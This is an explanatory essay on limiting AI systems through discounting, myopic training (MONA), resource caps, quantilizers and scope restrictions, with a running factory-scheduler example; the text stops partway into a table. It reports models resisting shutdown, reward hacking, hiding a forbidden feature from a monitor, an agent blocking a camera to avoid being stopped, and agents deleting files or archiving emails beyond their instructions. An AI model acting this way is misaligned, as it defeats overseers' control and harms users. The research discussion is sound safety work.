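A deadline does little to discourage an AI service from keeping itself switched on until its work is done, because doing so hardly diverts it from the task. In 2025 tests, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down even during short tasks.

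### Discounting later rewards

Developers can shorten a system's horizon without changing how long it runs. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, they usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 percent of its value, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 90 percent. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Researchers call γ the discount rate, though a higher γ discounts future rewards less.

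Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked out mathematically how the discount factor γ affects an agent's interest in power. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average score the agent could get from there by acting optimally, across many possible reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3. An agent therefore has more power when it has more options, and it has no options once it is shut down.

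Power also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In one of their examples, the agent can stay in one state forever or visit a second state, but it must return after each visit. The power of its position is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

As γ approaches 0, this approaches 2/3, the same as for a free choice between two states, because only the agent's next move counts. At γ = 1 it is 7/12, because later steps count too and the agent can spend only every other step in the second state. An impatient agent and a patient one would therefore value the same position differently, even in the same environment.

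The clearest result is for the most patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, such an agent does best by avoiding any particular dead end. The proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose an agent can settle in any of a thousand states, one of which is shutdown, and only one state carries a reward. Shutdown is the best choice if it carries the reward, but in the other 999 cases the agent does better to stay on. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

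At the other extreme, when γ is zero, the agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. If every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, a move that leads to many further options is no more likely to be best than one that leads to few. This supports Drexler's idea that dangerous subgoals need a long horizon.

Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate between 0 and 1, though only in environments with symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. In those environments, making an agent less patient does not remove this tendency unless the agent stops caring about the future altogether. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that develops this theory, suggests that greedier agents may tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted agents long-term power. The one-minute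 detour fits the short-term pattern because it is a small acquisition that quickly benefits the agent.

These theorems describe optimal agents in simplified worlds, and Turner and colleagues say the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. "Most reward functions" means most of the ways to assign rewards to states, but developers don't choose rewards at random. The theory also reveals little about run length, because its agent never has to stop.

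Discounting also has a practical weakness, because it never reduces distant rewards to zero. With γ at 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its value, but a system would still give up one point now for a large enough reward at that distance. A strict cut-off before that step would give the reward no weight.

### Selection that rewards patience

Myopic training is the strictest version of a short horizon. It rewards each step or episode only for its own result. In reinforcement learning, developers can do this by setting the discount factor γ to zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that myopic training can fail even when the reward is unchanged, so it does not guarantee a short horizon.

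They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward at each step depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected one step earlier | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated one step earlier | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more at the current step but loses it a whole point at the next. A myopic agent, which ignores the future, should therefore always defect. Cooperation is the bad outcome here, because it means the agent is giving up points now to gain more later. With the discount factor γ set to zero and an ordinary learning method, the agents defected as expected.

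The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had γ at zero, but many now cooperated. A learner that had cooperated earlier was already receiving the benefit when the method compared scores, so it tended to survive and be copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

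The selection process's longer time horizon explains only part of this, because it happened even when the method compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the selection process also picked up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so cooperation appears together with high rewards. They found the same problem in Q-learning, a simple method, with no selection between learners. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

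Something similar could happen at the factory. Suppose the manager runs twenty copies of the scheduler, scores each one only on the current day's schedule, and at the end of the month keeps the copies with the best recent scores. A copy that spent its first week winning favours from a haulage firm would have better schedules in its fourth week, so the manager would keep it, even though it was never directly rewarded for that investment.

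As one remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited the next one. This brought cooperation down to nearly the original level in most cases, although it still reached 20 percent with ten learners and a comparison at every step. Rotation did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article increased their interest in the subject and could also drive some users away. Recommenders trained with population-based selection learned to predict clicks faster, but they also changed their audience faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, so testing weaker ones would not have revealed it.

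These learners were tiny compared with a language model. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determined how often the agent defected. The experiments show that a short-horizon reward can fail to produce short-horizon behavior, but not how often this happens in large systems.

### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

By 2025, developers were training language models with reinforcement learning over several steps at a time, and the question had become more practical. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied it as a problem of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early step that sets up a later one, and these are much harder for people to spot than single-step hacks.

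Like the detour, a hack of several steps is an investment because the agent puts in effort now to collect a high reward later. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2025), described reward tampering this way in an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA. If training optimizes only one step at a time, the agent gets no credit for the earlier effort.

On its own, though, a one-step horizon would make a system useless for many jobs, since fetching an empty bucket earns nothing until there is water in the cauldron. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gets round this by having an overseer judge how useful each action is likely to be later. If r₁ is the reward for the current step and r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to maximise the expected value of

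r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and MONA trains it to maximise

r₁ + A

where A is the overseer's approval of the current action. The approval must come from a prediction, and the overseer must not base it on what actually happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with this objective, the agent has no incentive at any step to control later states or later rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step.

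The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any code would pass. It got high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards and wrote better code.

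In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty and still scored higher than should have been possible without that information. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same figures with more suspicion when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model could without using nationality, and its decisions hardly changed when the researchers switched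 the nationality.

Both methods used the same monitor and rewards, and differed only in whether the reward for the final decision could influence how the model learned to write the summary. So MONA prevented the hack even though the monitor could not detect it. The task was somewhat artificial, because the researchers built the bias into the data and limited each run to two steps.

The third environment is the most relevant to time limits. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushes in one box and the run ends. With a long enough horizon, it learns to block the camera so that it can push in a second box, which is a very simple form of learning to avoid being stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera,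 but it also did the job better when the overseer's approval was unreliable. Even when the approval was very noisy, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

A deadline alone would not have stopped the agent from blocking the camera if it still had time to push in the second box. MONA removes the incentive to act for later reward within the same run, where the payback calculation showed that a deadline is weakest. Under MONA, the scheduler would earn credit for renting a machine in minute five only if the overseer thought renting it was a good idea.

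### Approval and its costs

MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking how well it did. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy towards the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safest when the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the job themselves, but this also restricts the system most. An overseer who instead waits for the real outcome and works backwards from it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

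Consequences are hard to predict, so it is easier to judge an action after seeing its results. Suppose the scheduler emails a haulage firm to ask for a lower price. Ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the email if the firm lowered its price. With myopic training, an overseer has to judge the email before the firm replies. This is a lot of work for the overseer, and the system cannot learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see.

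Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it, since no overseer would have approved. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward might be wrong, a move that nobody understands could be brilliant or a hack, and training with MONA loses the brilliant moves in order to avoid the hacks. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

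A more basic objection is that short-sighted training need not produce a system that thinks only in the short term. To predict which actions an overseer will approve, a model may need to work out their distant consequences, just as the overseer does. If the approval for each action exactly matched the total future reward from it, a system that maximised approval one step at a time would make the same choices as one that planned for the whole future. For example, an overseer who believes that the factory needs more computers will teach the scheduler to acquire them.

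Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic optimisation in 2020 and warned that a model can learn to do its own optimising while it works. They agree that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour, and that a model whose developers gave it a lasting character might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. Drexler makes a related argument in section 18.4, that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards. He means this as reassurance, but it also implies that a short horizon in the reward is only indirect evidence of how far ahead the finished system looks.

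The best argument for myopic training still holds despite this objection, because it concerns mistakes. When a system searches over whole plans for the highest final reward, a small error in the reward can make a terrible plan score highest. An error in approval usually affects the judgment of a single action, so the overseer would have to approve one bad step after another for a dangerous plan to go ahead. A careful overseer can penalise bad steps in ordinary training too, but only steps the overseer recognises as bad. In the loan experiment the monitor did not recognise them, and only the myopic method avoided the hack. The evidence so far therefore favours myopic training on this point, though it comes from very small tasks.

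MONA does not discourage a hack that fits inside one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each expected test and returns the right answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. They say this could severely restrict a very capable system, though nobody knows how severely. If the scheduler's step is a full minute of work and it needs only a few seconds to rent a machine and use it, it can do both before the overseer has anything to evaluate.

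## Limits on resources

The scheduler can rent a machine in a few seconds, so neither a deadline nor an overseer who checks every minute would prevent it. But renting costs money, and the factory can limit spending directly. It can add a penalty for spending to the scheduler's objective, so that renting lowers the score, or set a hard cap on the billing account, so that payments above the cap fail.

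Under a price, a scheduler that has found a good schedule for 3 dollars stops there if nothing further is worth its cost. With only a cap of 50 dollars, spending up to that amount doesn't lower its score, so it gains by spending all of it on any improvement, however slight. A factory can easily use both, so that the cap still limits spending if training fails to make the system sensitive to cost.

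A budget written into the instructions is weaker than either. If the manager tells a language model to spend no more than 50 dollars, the account will still pay for purchases above that amount, so the limit depends on how well the model follows instructions.

### Drexler's case for prices and caps

Drexler's case for a price on computation, in section 8.5, rests on his expectation that efficient systems lose their off-task abilities. Developers can strengthen that pressure by setting the weight on computation above the market price, which helps when irrelevant planning uses very little electricity. If a line of planning uses a thousandth of a cent of electricity, a weight of a thousand times the market price raises the penalty to one cent. But the same weight applies to useful work, because the penalty depends on the number of operations and not on their purpose. Using two cents' worth of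 electricity to check whether the drivers' hours are legal would lower the scheduler's score by 20 dollars, and training might well remove the check. So developers can raise the weight only until it starts to make the system worse at its job.

His point about withheld information, which he repeats in section 9.4, also supports caps on resources, since a scheduler with no access to money cannot buy a lorry. However, he again relies mainly on optimisation to limit resources. He concedes that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but says these will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives".

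That wording allows unknown tasks that use few resources, and ones that use many but help with the objective, such as renting a machine. Drexler makes a broader claim in section 11.6, that optimised components of AI development systems will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The reasoning in section 9.4 supports this only for daydreams long enough to use appreciable resources.

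### Ways around a budget

A billing account records only what the factory pays, so it could miss the scheduler's use of a free trial, a supplier's credit, an idle office computer or an employee's time. If the objective penalises only the factory's spending, the scheduler raises its score by shifting costs to somebody else. A cap has a similar effect once the budget is spent, because the scheduler can improve the schedule only by using uncounted resources. A resource limit can therefore create a reason to acquire resources, which is one of the subgoals the limit was meant to remove.

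The scheduler could also save up money. If its cap is 50 dollars a day and it needs little on most days, it could spend the rest on prepaid credit from a cloud provider. The cap allows 12,500 dollars over 250 working days, so the saved credit might pay for something that no single day's budget could.

A system can also get around its budget by handing work to another system. A scheduler with a cap on its own computation could send the hard part of a problem to an outside AI service, using only the computation needed to write one message. Drexler's suggestion of giving systems efficient outside tools encourages this kind of delegation. Delegation is harmless if the developers chose the tool and count all the computation it uses against the scheduler's budget. Otherwise, restricting internal computation just moves the computation elsewhere. Budgets shared by several services raise further problems.

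The most serious gap in resource limits is that some harmful plans need few resources. Writing a supplier a false email of a few hundred words takes far less computation than planning a day's deliveries, so any cap that lets the scheduler do its job also leaves room for the email. Resource limits are much better at preventing plans that need a great deal of computation or money, such as training a successor or running a long campaign of break-ins.

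### What a larger budget buys

The protection a cap gives against those larger plans depends on how quickly success rises as a model uses more resources. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this for cyber-attacks. It built two practice networks, one that takes 32 steps to attack and one, modelled on an industrial control system, that takes seven. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these networks, with different limits on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

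Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount of success. AISI found this pattern in its success rates on cyber tasks and noted that testers need exponentially larger budgets to get modest gains on hard tasks. The curve at first seems discouraging for anyone setting a cap, because cutting a system's token budget by 90 percent undoes only a little over three doublings and can leave much of its ability intact.

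A cap can work better when the harmful plan is much longer than the job. AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The minimum rose with the time a human expert would need, though it varied a lot around the trend. If making a schedule takes 100,000 tokens and a break-in takes 10 million, a cap of 1 million allows the schedule and probably prevents the break-in. AISI warns that these minimums may change as models improve.

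The benefit of extra computation also depends on the type of work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, in AISI's tests, extra computation helped most where agents could check their own work, as they can by running code or testing an exploit. It helped very little where feedback was missing or delayed. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model reached its plateau within the standard budget. The operator of a medical service could therefore cap its tokens near that plateau and lose almost no performance, while withholding the extra tokens that would make it better at hacking. A similar cap on a service that writes software would also limit its proper work, which benefits from the same extra tokens.

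A claim about what a system can do is therefore incomplete without a budget. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, treats ability as a curve of score against spending. On most of today's tasks, it draws the curve for AI agents as flattening sooner than the curve for people. An agent could then beat a person when each has 50 dollars to spend but lose when each has 5,000. Tests with small budgets can also make a model look safer than it is, as AISI warned in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If the factory tests its scheduler with 50 dollars, it learns only what the scheduler can do for that amount at current prices.

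### A cap that loosens

Those prices have been falling fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined records of token prices with the number of tokens that models used on standard tests. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among the most cost-effective models. At that rate, 50 dollars buys 25 to 100 times as much after two years, so the factory would have to cut its limit to between 50 cents and 2 dollars to keep it as tight as it was.

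Prices fell fastest for the most capable systems. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7 in the lowest. So a fixed cap loosens fastest for the abilities that a worried client would most want to limit. The cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, which partly offsets this, so a cap can keep the latest abilities out of reach for a while. But at the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, a plan that needs 5,000 dollars of computation today will fit under a 50-dollar cap in two to three years.

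Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 13 a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model able to reach the score and includes the cost of all the tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that one OpenAI model from early 2025 answered GPQA questions at an average of 30 cents each, and that less than 18 months later another matched its score for 0.04 cents a question. Fifty dollars bought about 170 answers at the old price and 125,000 at the new one. The cost falls by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance and by 32 percent a quarter two years later, which is still nearly a factor of five a year. However, developers may have trained some models specifically for the tests, which would exaggerate the savings on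 ordinary work.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu's index tracks posted prices across the whole market and adjusts them for capability, which Zhu estimated from thousands of test scores. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. At 40 percent a year, 50 dollars buys almost three times as much after two years. Even the cheapest listings above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level, so averaging over expensive models is not the only cause of the gap.

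The price per token can also mislead, because newer models often use more tokens on a task. An August 2026 version of Zhu's paper reported a result for the price per completed task, but the revised version withdraws it. One way of calculating the trend shows the logarithm of the price rising by 0.79 a year, another shows it falling by 0.48, and every margin of error includes no change. Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. So Zhu's data neither support nor contradict the steep falls that the other researchers found on test questions.

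For the factory, the right figure depends on who chooses the model. Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7 percent a year, and that nearly all of the overall decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. If the factory keeps the same model for two years, its cap should buy only slightly more by the end. The steeper figures become more relevant if it upgrades regularly or lets the scheduler buy from whichever provider is cheapest. Keeping an old model gives less protection if the scheduler can spend its 50 dollars on the services of a new one.

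A price inside the objective can loosen too. Suppose that quality rises with the logarithm of computation, as success did in AISI's tests, and that the scheduler spends x dollars to maximise

a + b log₂(x) − λx

where a and b describe the curve and λ is the weight on each dollar. If a dollar later buys k times as much computation, the formula becomes

a + b log₂(k) + b log₂(x) − λx

The new term does not depend on how much the scheduler spends, so the best x does not change. The scheduler still spends the same number of dollars but gets k times as much computation.

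Drexler lets developers choose the weights, so they can partly fix this by weighting operations instead of dollars. Operators can also cap operations. Either approach removes the effect of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, but better algorithms still get more out of each operation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms lower prices by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. After two years, an unchanged cap on operations would allow about 10 times as much work, and possibly as little as 2 or as much as 45 times.

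A fixed cap on tokens also allows more work than it used to. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of AISI's corporate attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. AISI also estimated the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability on 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, by February 2026, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Whatever unit the operator uses, somebody has to lower the cap whenever the factory adopts a better model.

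### Limiting the search

Developers can also limit how hard a system searches for a high score, regardless of how many resources the search uses. Jessica Taylor proposed one such system, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, which is the probability that some trusted source, such as an experienced human dispatcher, would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact version, in which a plan wholly inside the top group has its base probability divided by q, and no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

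Suppose the dispatcher would choose a routine schedule worth 60 points on 90 percent of days, a good one worth 80 on 9 percent, and an excellent one worth 90 on 0.99 percent. On the remaining 0.01 percent, the dispatcher would cancel a rival's bookings with false emails, freeing enough lorries for a schedule worth 99. The fraud costs almost nothing, so a budget would not prevent it, and a system that maximised the score would choose it every time.

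| q | Chance of fraud | Chance of an excellent schedule | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the dispatcher) | 0.01% | 0.99% | 62.1 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 81.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 90.1 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 90.9 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0% | 99.0 |

Mild selection provides most of the benefit. With q at 10 percent, the scheduler does far better than the dispatcher and commits fraud once in a thousand days on average. Lowering q to 1 percent gains another nine points but makes fraud ten times as likely. Lowering it again to 0.1 percent gains less than one more point and makes fraud another ten times as likely.

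A cap on computation limits the search as well, but less dependably. Suppose the scheduler draws plans at random from the dispatcher's distribution, at 50 cents each, and uses the best one. Fifty dollars buys 100 plans, and the chance that at least one of them is the fraud is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent has the same risk. If 50 dollars later buys 25 to 100 times as much computation, the scheduler can draw 2,500 to 10,000 plans, and the chance of fraud rises to between 22 and 63 percent. The quantilizer's risk would stay at 1 percent until somebody changed q or the base distribution.

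The one percent risk is per day, however, so the chance of at least one fraud over 250 working days is 92 percent. Even with q at 10 percent, the yearly chance is 22 percent. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to rare choices than to those a service makes every morning. There is also no settled way to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies the idea to systems that learn from rewards, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it runs.

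The method also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where the choice is very likely to be safe. If the dispatcher had broken the law on drivers' hours on 5 percent of days, and those schedules scored above all the legal ones, a quantilizer with q at 10 percent would break the law on half of days. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. A factory may have years of schedules that it can check for illegal hours, but a client who wants something nobody has done before has no such record.

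## Limits on scope

The factory could give the scheduler no way to send email, which would stop it from cancelling a rival's bookings with false emails. This is a scope limit, and it works by removing options, whereas a budget would not prevent the false emails.

Suppose the scheduler picks the plan a with the highest score U(a) from a set A of possible plans. A task limit or a penalty on computation changes U, and it helps only if training produces a system that follows the new U. A scope limit replaces A with a smaller set B. If no plan in B sends an email, the scheduler sends none, whatever U is, even if the developers instilled that U by accident.

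A scope limit excludes a kind of action, even one that takes a second and costs nothing, whereas a deadline or a billing cap excludes only plans that are too long or too expensive. The drawback is that a scope limit also excludes useful actions of the same kind. For example, a scheduler without email can't warn a customer that a lorry is running late.

### Restrictions at the boundary

In sections 9 and 12.7, Drexler lists restrictions that developers can apply from outside a system, such as withholding information. Cancelling a rival's booking probably requires the booking reference, which the factory need not give the scheduler. A client can't remove general knowledge that a language model has already learned, but it can still withhold passwords, customer lists and booking references, which are mostly absent from training data. Drexler admits that inference blurs this limit. For example,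 the scheduler might infer from the order book that a customer is in financial trouble, even if nobody has told it.

Developers can also limit a model's size, for instance by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. A scheduler with a million two-byte parameters takes up 2 megabytes, about the size of a few long novels in plain text, so it could not contain an encyclopaedia. But a size limit does not determine which knowledge the model keeps, and a model sized for one task may have room for others. Drexler reports in section 21.4 that Google trained one translation model on 12 language pairs, using no more parameters than its model for a single pair, and that it performed nearly as well as the best single-pair models.

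A third restriction limits what a system retains between runs. The operator can start the scheduler each morning from the same saved copy, but then it never learns that a certain road is slow on Fridays. The factory could instead save one average travel time for each road and day, and discard everything else. The scheduler would then improve from week to week, with little room to store other information, such as a password, for its next run.

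Finally, developers can restrict which other services a system may call. In Drexler's example (section 9.7), a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a service for making poisons could trigger a warning. The delivery scheduler could have access to a route planner and traffic reports but not to email or payments. This works best when the services are separate. If one general model plans routes, writes letters and negotiates prices, the log records only that the scheduler called that model, and somebody has to read the requests to find out why.

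### Knowledge and reach

Drexler's ideal translator knows nearly everything about the world but still has a bounded task, so his safety argument does not depend on narrow knowledge. In section 21.2 he accepts that tightly limiting a system's knowledge could restrict what it can do, but he treats this as an optional precaution.

The translator's scope is also strictly limited in another way, because it can only return text. The example supports the view that a system can safely know a great deal when it can change very little, but it provides no evidence about a translator that can also send email and spend money. Limits on what a system can change therefore deserve more weight than limits on what it knows.

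### What one file leaves open

The delivery scheduler can read the order book and write one file. If the permissions work, it can't rent machines, email suppliers, alter the orders or copy itself to another computer. This rules out most direct ways to pursue the goals on Bostrom's list, even if training has gone badly wrong.

The file still has effects, because a dispatcher reads it and drivers follow it. If the scheduler can write free text, it could add a note asking the dispatcher to cancel a rival's booking, or claiming that the scheduler needs an email account to confirm deliveries. The permissions limit what the scheduler does itself, but it could still persuade the dispatcher, who has all the access it lacks, to act for it or give it more access.

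The factory can narrow this opening by fixing the file's format. Suppose each of 100 orders gets one of 10 lorries and one of 48 half-hour slots, and the software rejects anything else. The scheduler can then no longer write a note, but it can still choose among 480¹⁰⁰ schedules (about 10²⁶⁸). Some of those would make drivers break the law on working hours or leave the same customer waiting every day. A separate check can catch the illegal hours, but somebody would have to compare schedules over many days to notice the customer who always waits.

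Whether the scheduler gains by persuading the dispatcher depends on how it is scored. In section 25, Drexler distinguishes advice optimised for its actual results from advice optimised for the results it would have if the client followed it. A scheduler scored on actual deliveries scores higher when the dispatcher accepts its plan, so it has an incentive to make the plan look better than it is. If the score instead assumes that the dispatcher follows the plan, persuasion does not raise it. Drexler expects that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

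### Low-impact objectives

File permissions block only the channels that somebody has thought of. A low-impact objective, the internal form of the same limit, is meant to penalise wide effects through any channel. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* proposes the utility function

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ sets how heavily impact counts. R takes the place of the side-effects term in the delivery service's formula, and most of the difficulty lies in defining it, since every action changes the future somehow.

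Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI starts with one in which it never does. In one version of R, they describe the world by millions or even billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all of them, and X is the event that the AI starts, then

R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

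with the maximum taken over all combinations V. The penalty is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any combination. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the measurements.

R compares probabilities because small actions sometimes have large results by accident. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, since many small things could have swung such an election and nobody could have predicted the effect of this one.

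Even with a good measure of impact, developers have to choose μ. Suppose an honest schedule has a u of 0.8 and an R of 0.1, a fraudulent one has a u of 1 and an R of 0.9, and doing nothing scores zero on both. The honest schedule is then the best choice for any μ between 0.25 and 8, which is a wide range. But the schedule is supposed to change where the lorries go, so an honest one could also have a large impact, and a discreet fraud might add little to it. If R is 0.4 for the honest schedule and 0.45 for the fraudulent one, no value of μ makes the honest schedule the best choice. The scheduler does nothing when μ is above about 2.2 and commits fraud when μ is lower. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that developers might lower μ a million times without seeing the AI act, and that the next reduction could make it dangerous.

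Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider exempting the AI's intended output from the penalty. R would then compare worlds where the AI wrote the file with worlds where some other program happened to produce the same file. It would not penalize the effects of the honest schedule, but it would still heavily penalize false emails. However, they point out that the exemption does not make the output itself safe. Like the file permissions, the internal limit does not cover what the scheduler achieves through the people who read the file.

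They suggest narrowing this gap by having the AI raise the probability of something that could easily have happened without it. For example, it might recommend one of a thousand stocks, where a random choice would have had a one in a thousand chance of picking the best performer. The factory could similarly let the scheduler choose among a thousand schedules drawn up by its old software. The scheduler could then do no worse than the worst of them, but it could not invent a better one.

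The approach also relies on the AI's own estimate of its impact, so a system that changed how it made that estimate could weaken the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and concluded that a formal definition of low impact was still elusive. Drexler offers a less formal substitute in section 22.5. A model trained to predict what people approve of would also contain information about which effects they consider significant, so a service could consult it without anyone having to list billions of variables. The model's reliability would depend on how well it predicts approval in unfamiliar cases, where a capable system is most likely to find an unexpected plan.

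### From ability to permission

The scheduler Drexler imagined had no off-task abilities. It would be fairly harmless with an email account because it could not write a persuasive letter. A general language model can, and the factory may use the same model for scheduling, answering customers and keeping the accounts. These roles differ mainly in the instructions the factory gives the model and the files and tools it lets the model use, so the restriction is now on what the model is permitted to do rather than on what it can do.

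Software enforces an access right, but an instruction, such as a budget written into a prompt, works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, note that conventional software defines exactly which actions are permitted and forbidden, while AI agents receive much of their authority in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages, although she asked only for suggestions. She loses nothing important.

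Access rights, such as read-only access, help less when the job requires the same kind of action that the user wants to prevent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond them. Both groups included spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting things. Blocking all spending would therefore have stopped the agent from doing its job, but allowing all spending would have let it overreach. None of the day's goals required private data, so participants could block access to it without interfering with the agent's job.

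More precise access rights can close part of the gap. The factory could let the scheduler email only the customers in today's order book, and only with a standard message about delays. But somebody has to design such a rule for each job, and clients want a general model largely because they can give it a new job in one sentence. Many clients will therefore grant broad access and rely on the instructions.

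### How well models keep to their instructions

Broad access led to serious damage in 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tests how often agents do more than a user has asked. Each of its 500 scenarios contains a harmless request that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one, a user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted every file in it, including the only copy of the credentials for a live database.

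The researchers ran the same three language models inside four agent programs, which supply a model with tools and decide when it must stop and ask. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent overstepped, followed by the share of tasks that each program completed:

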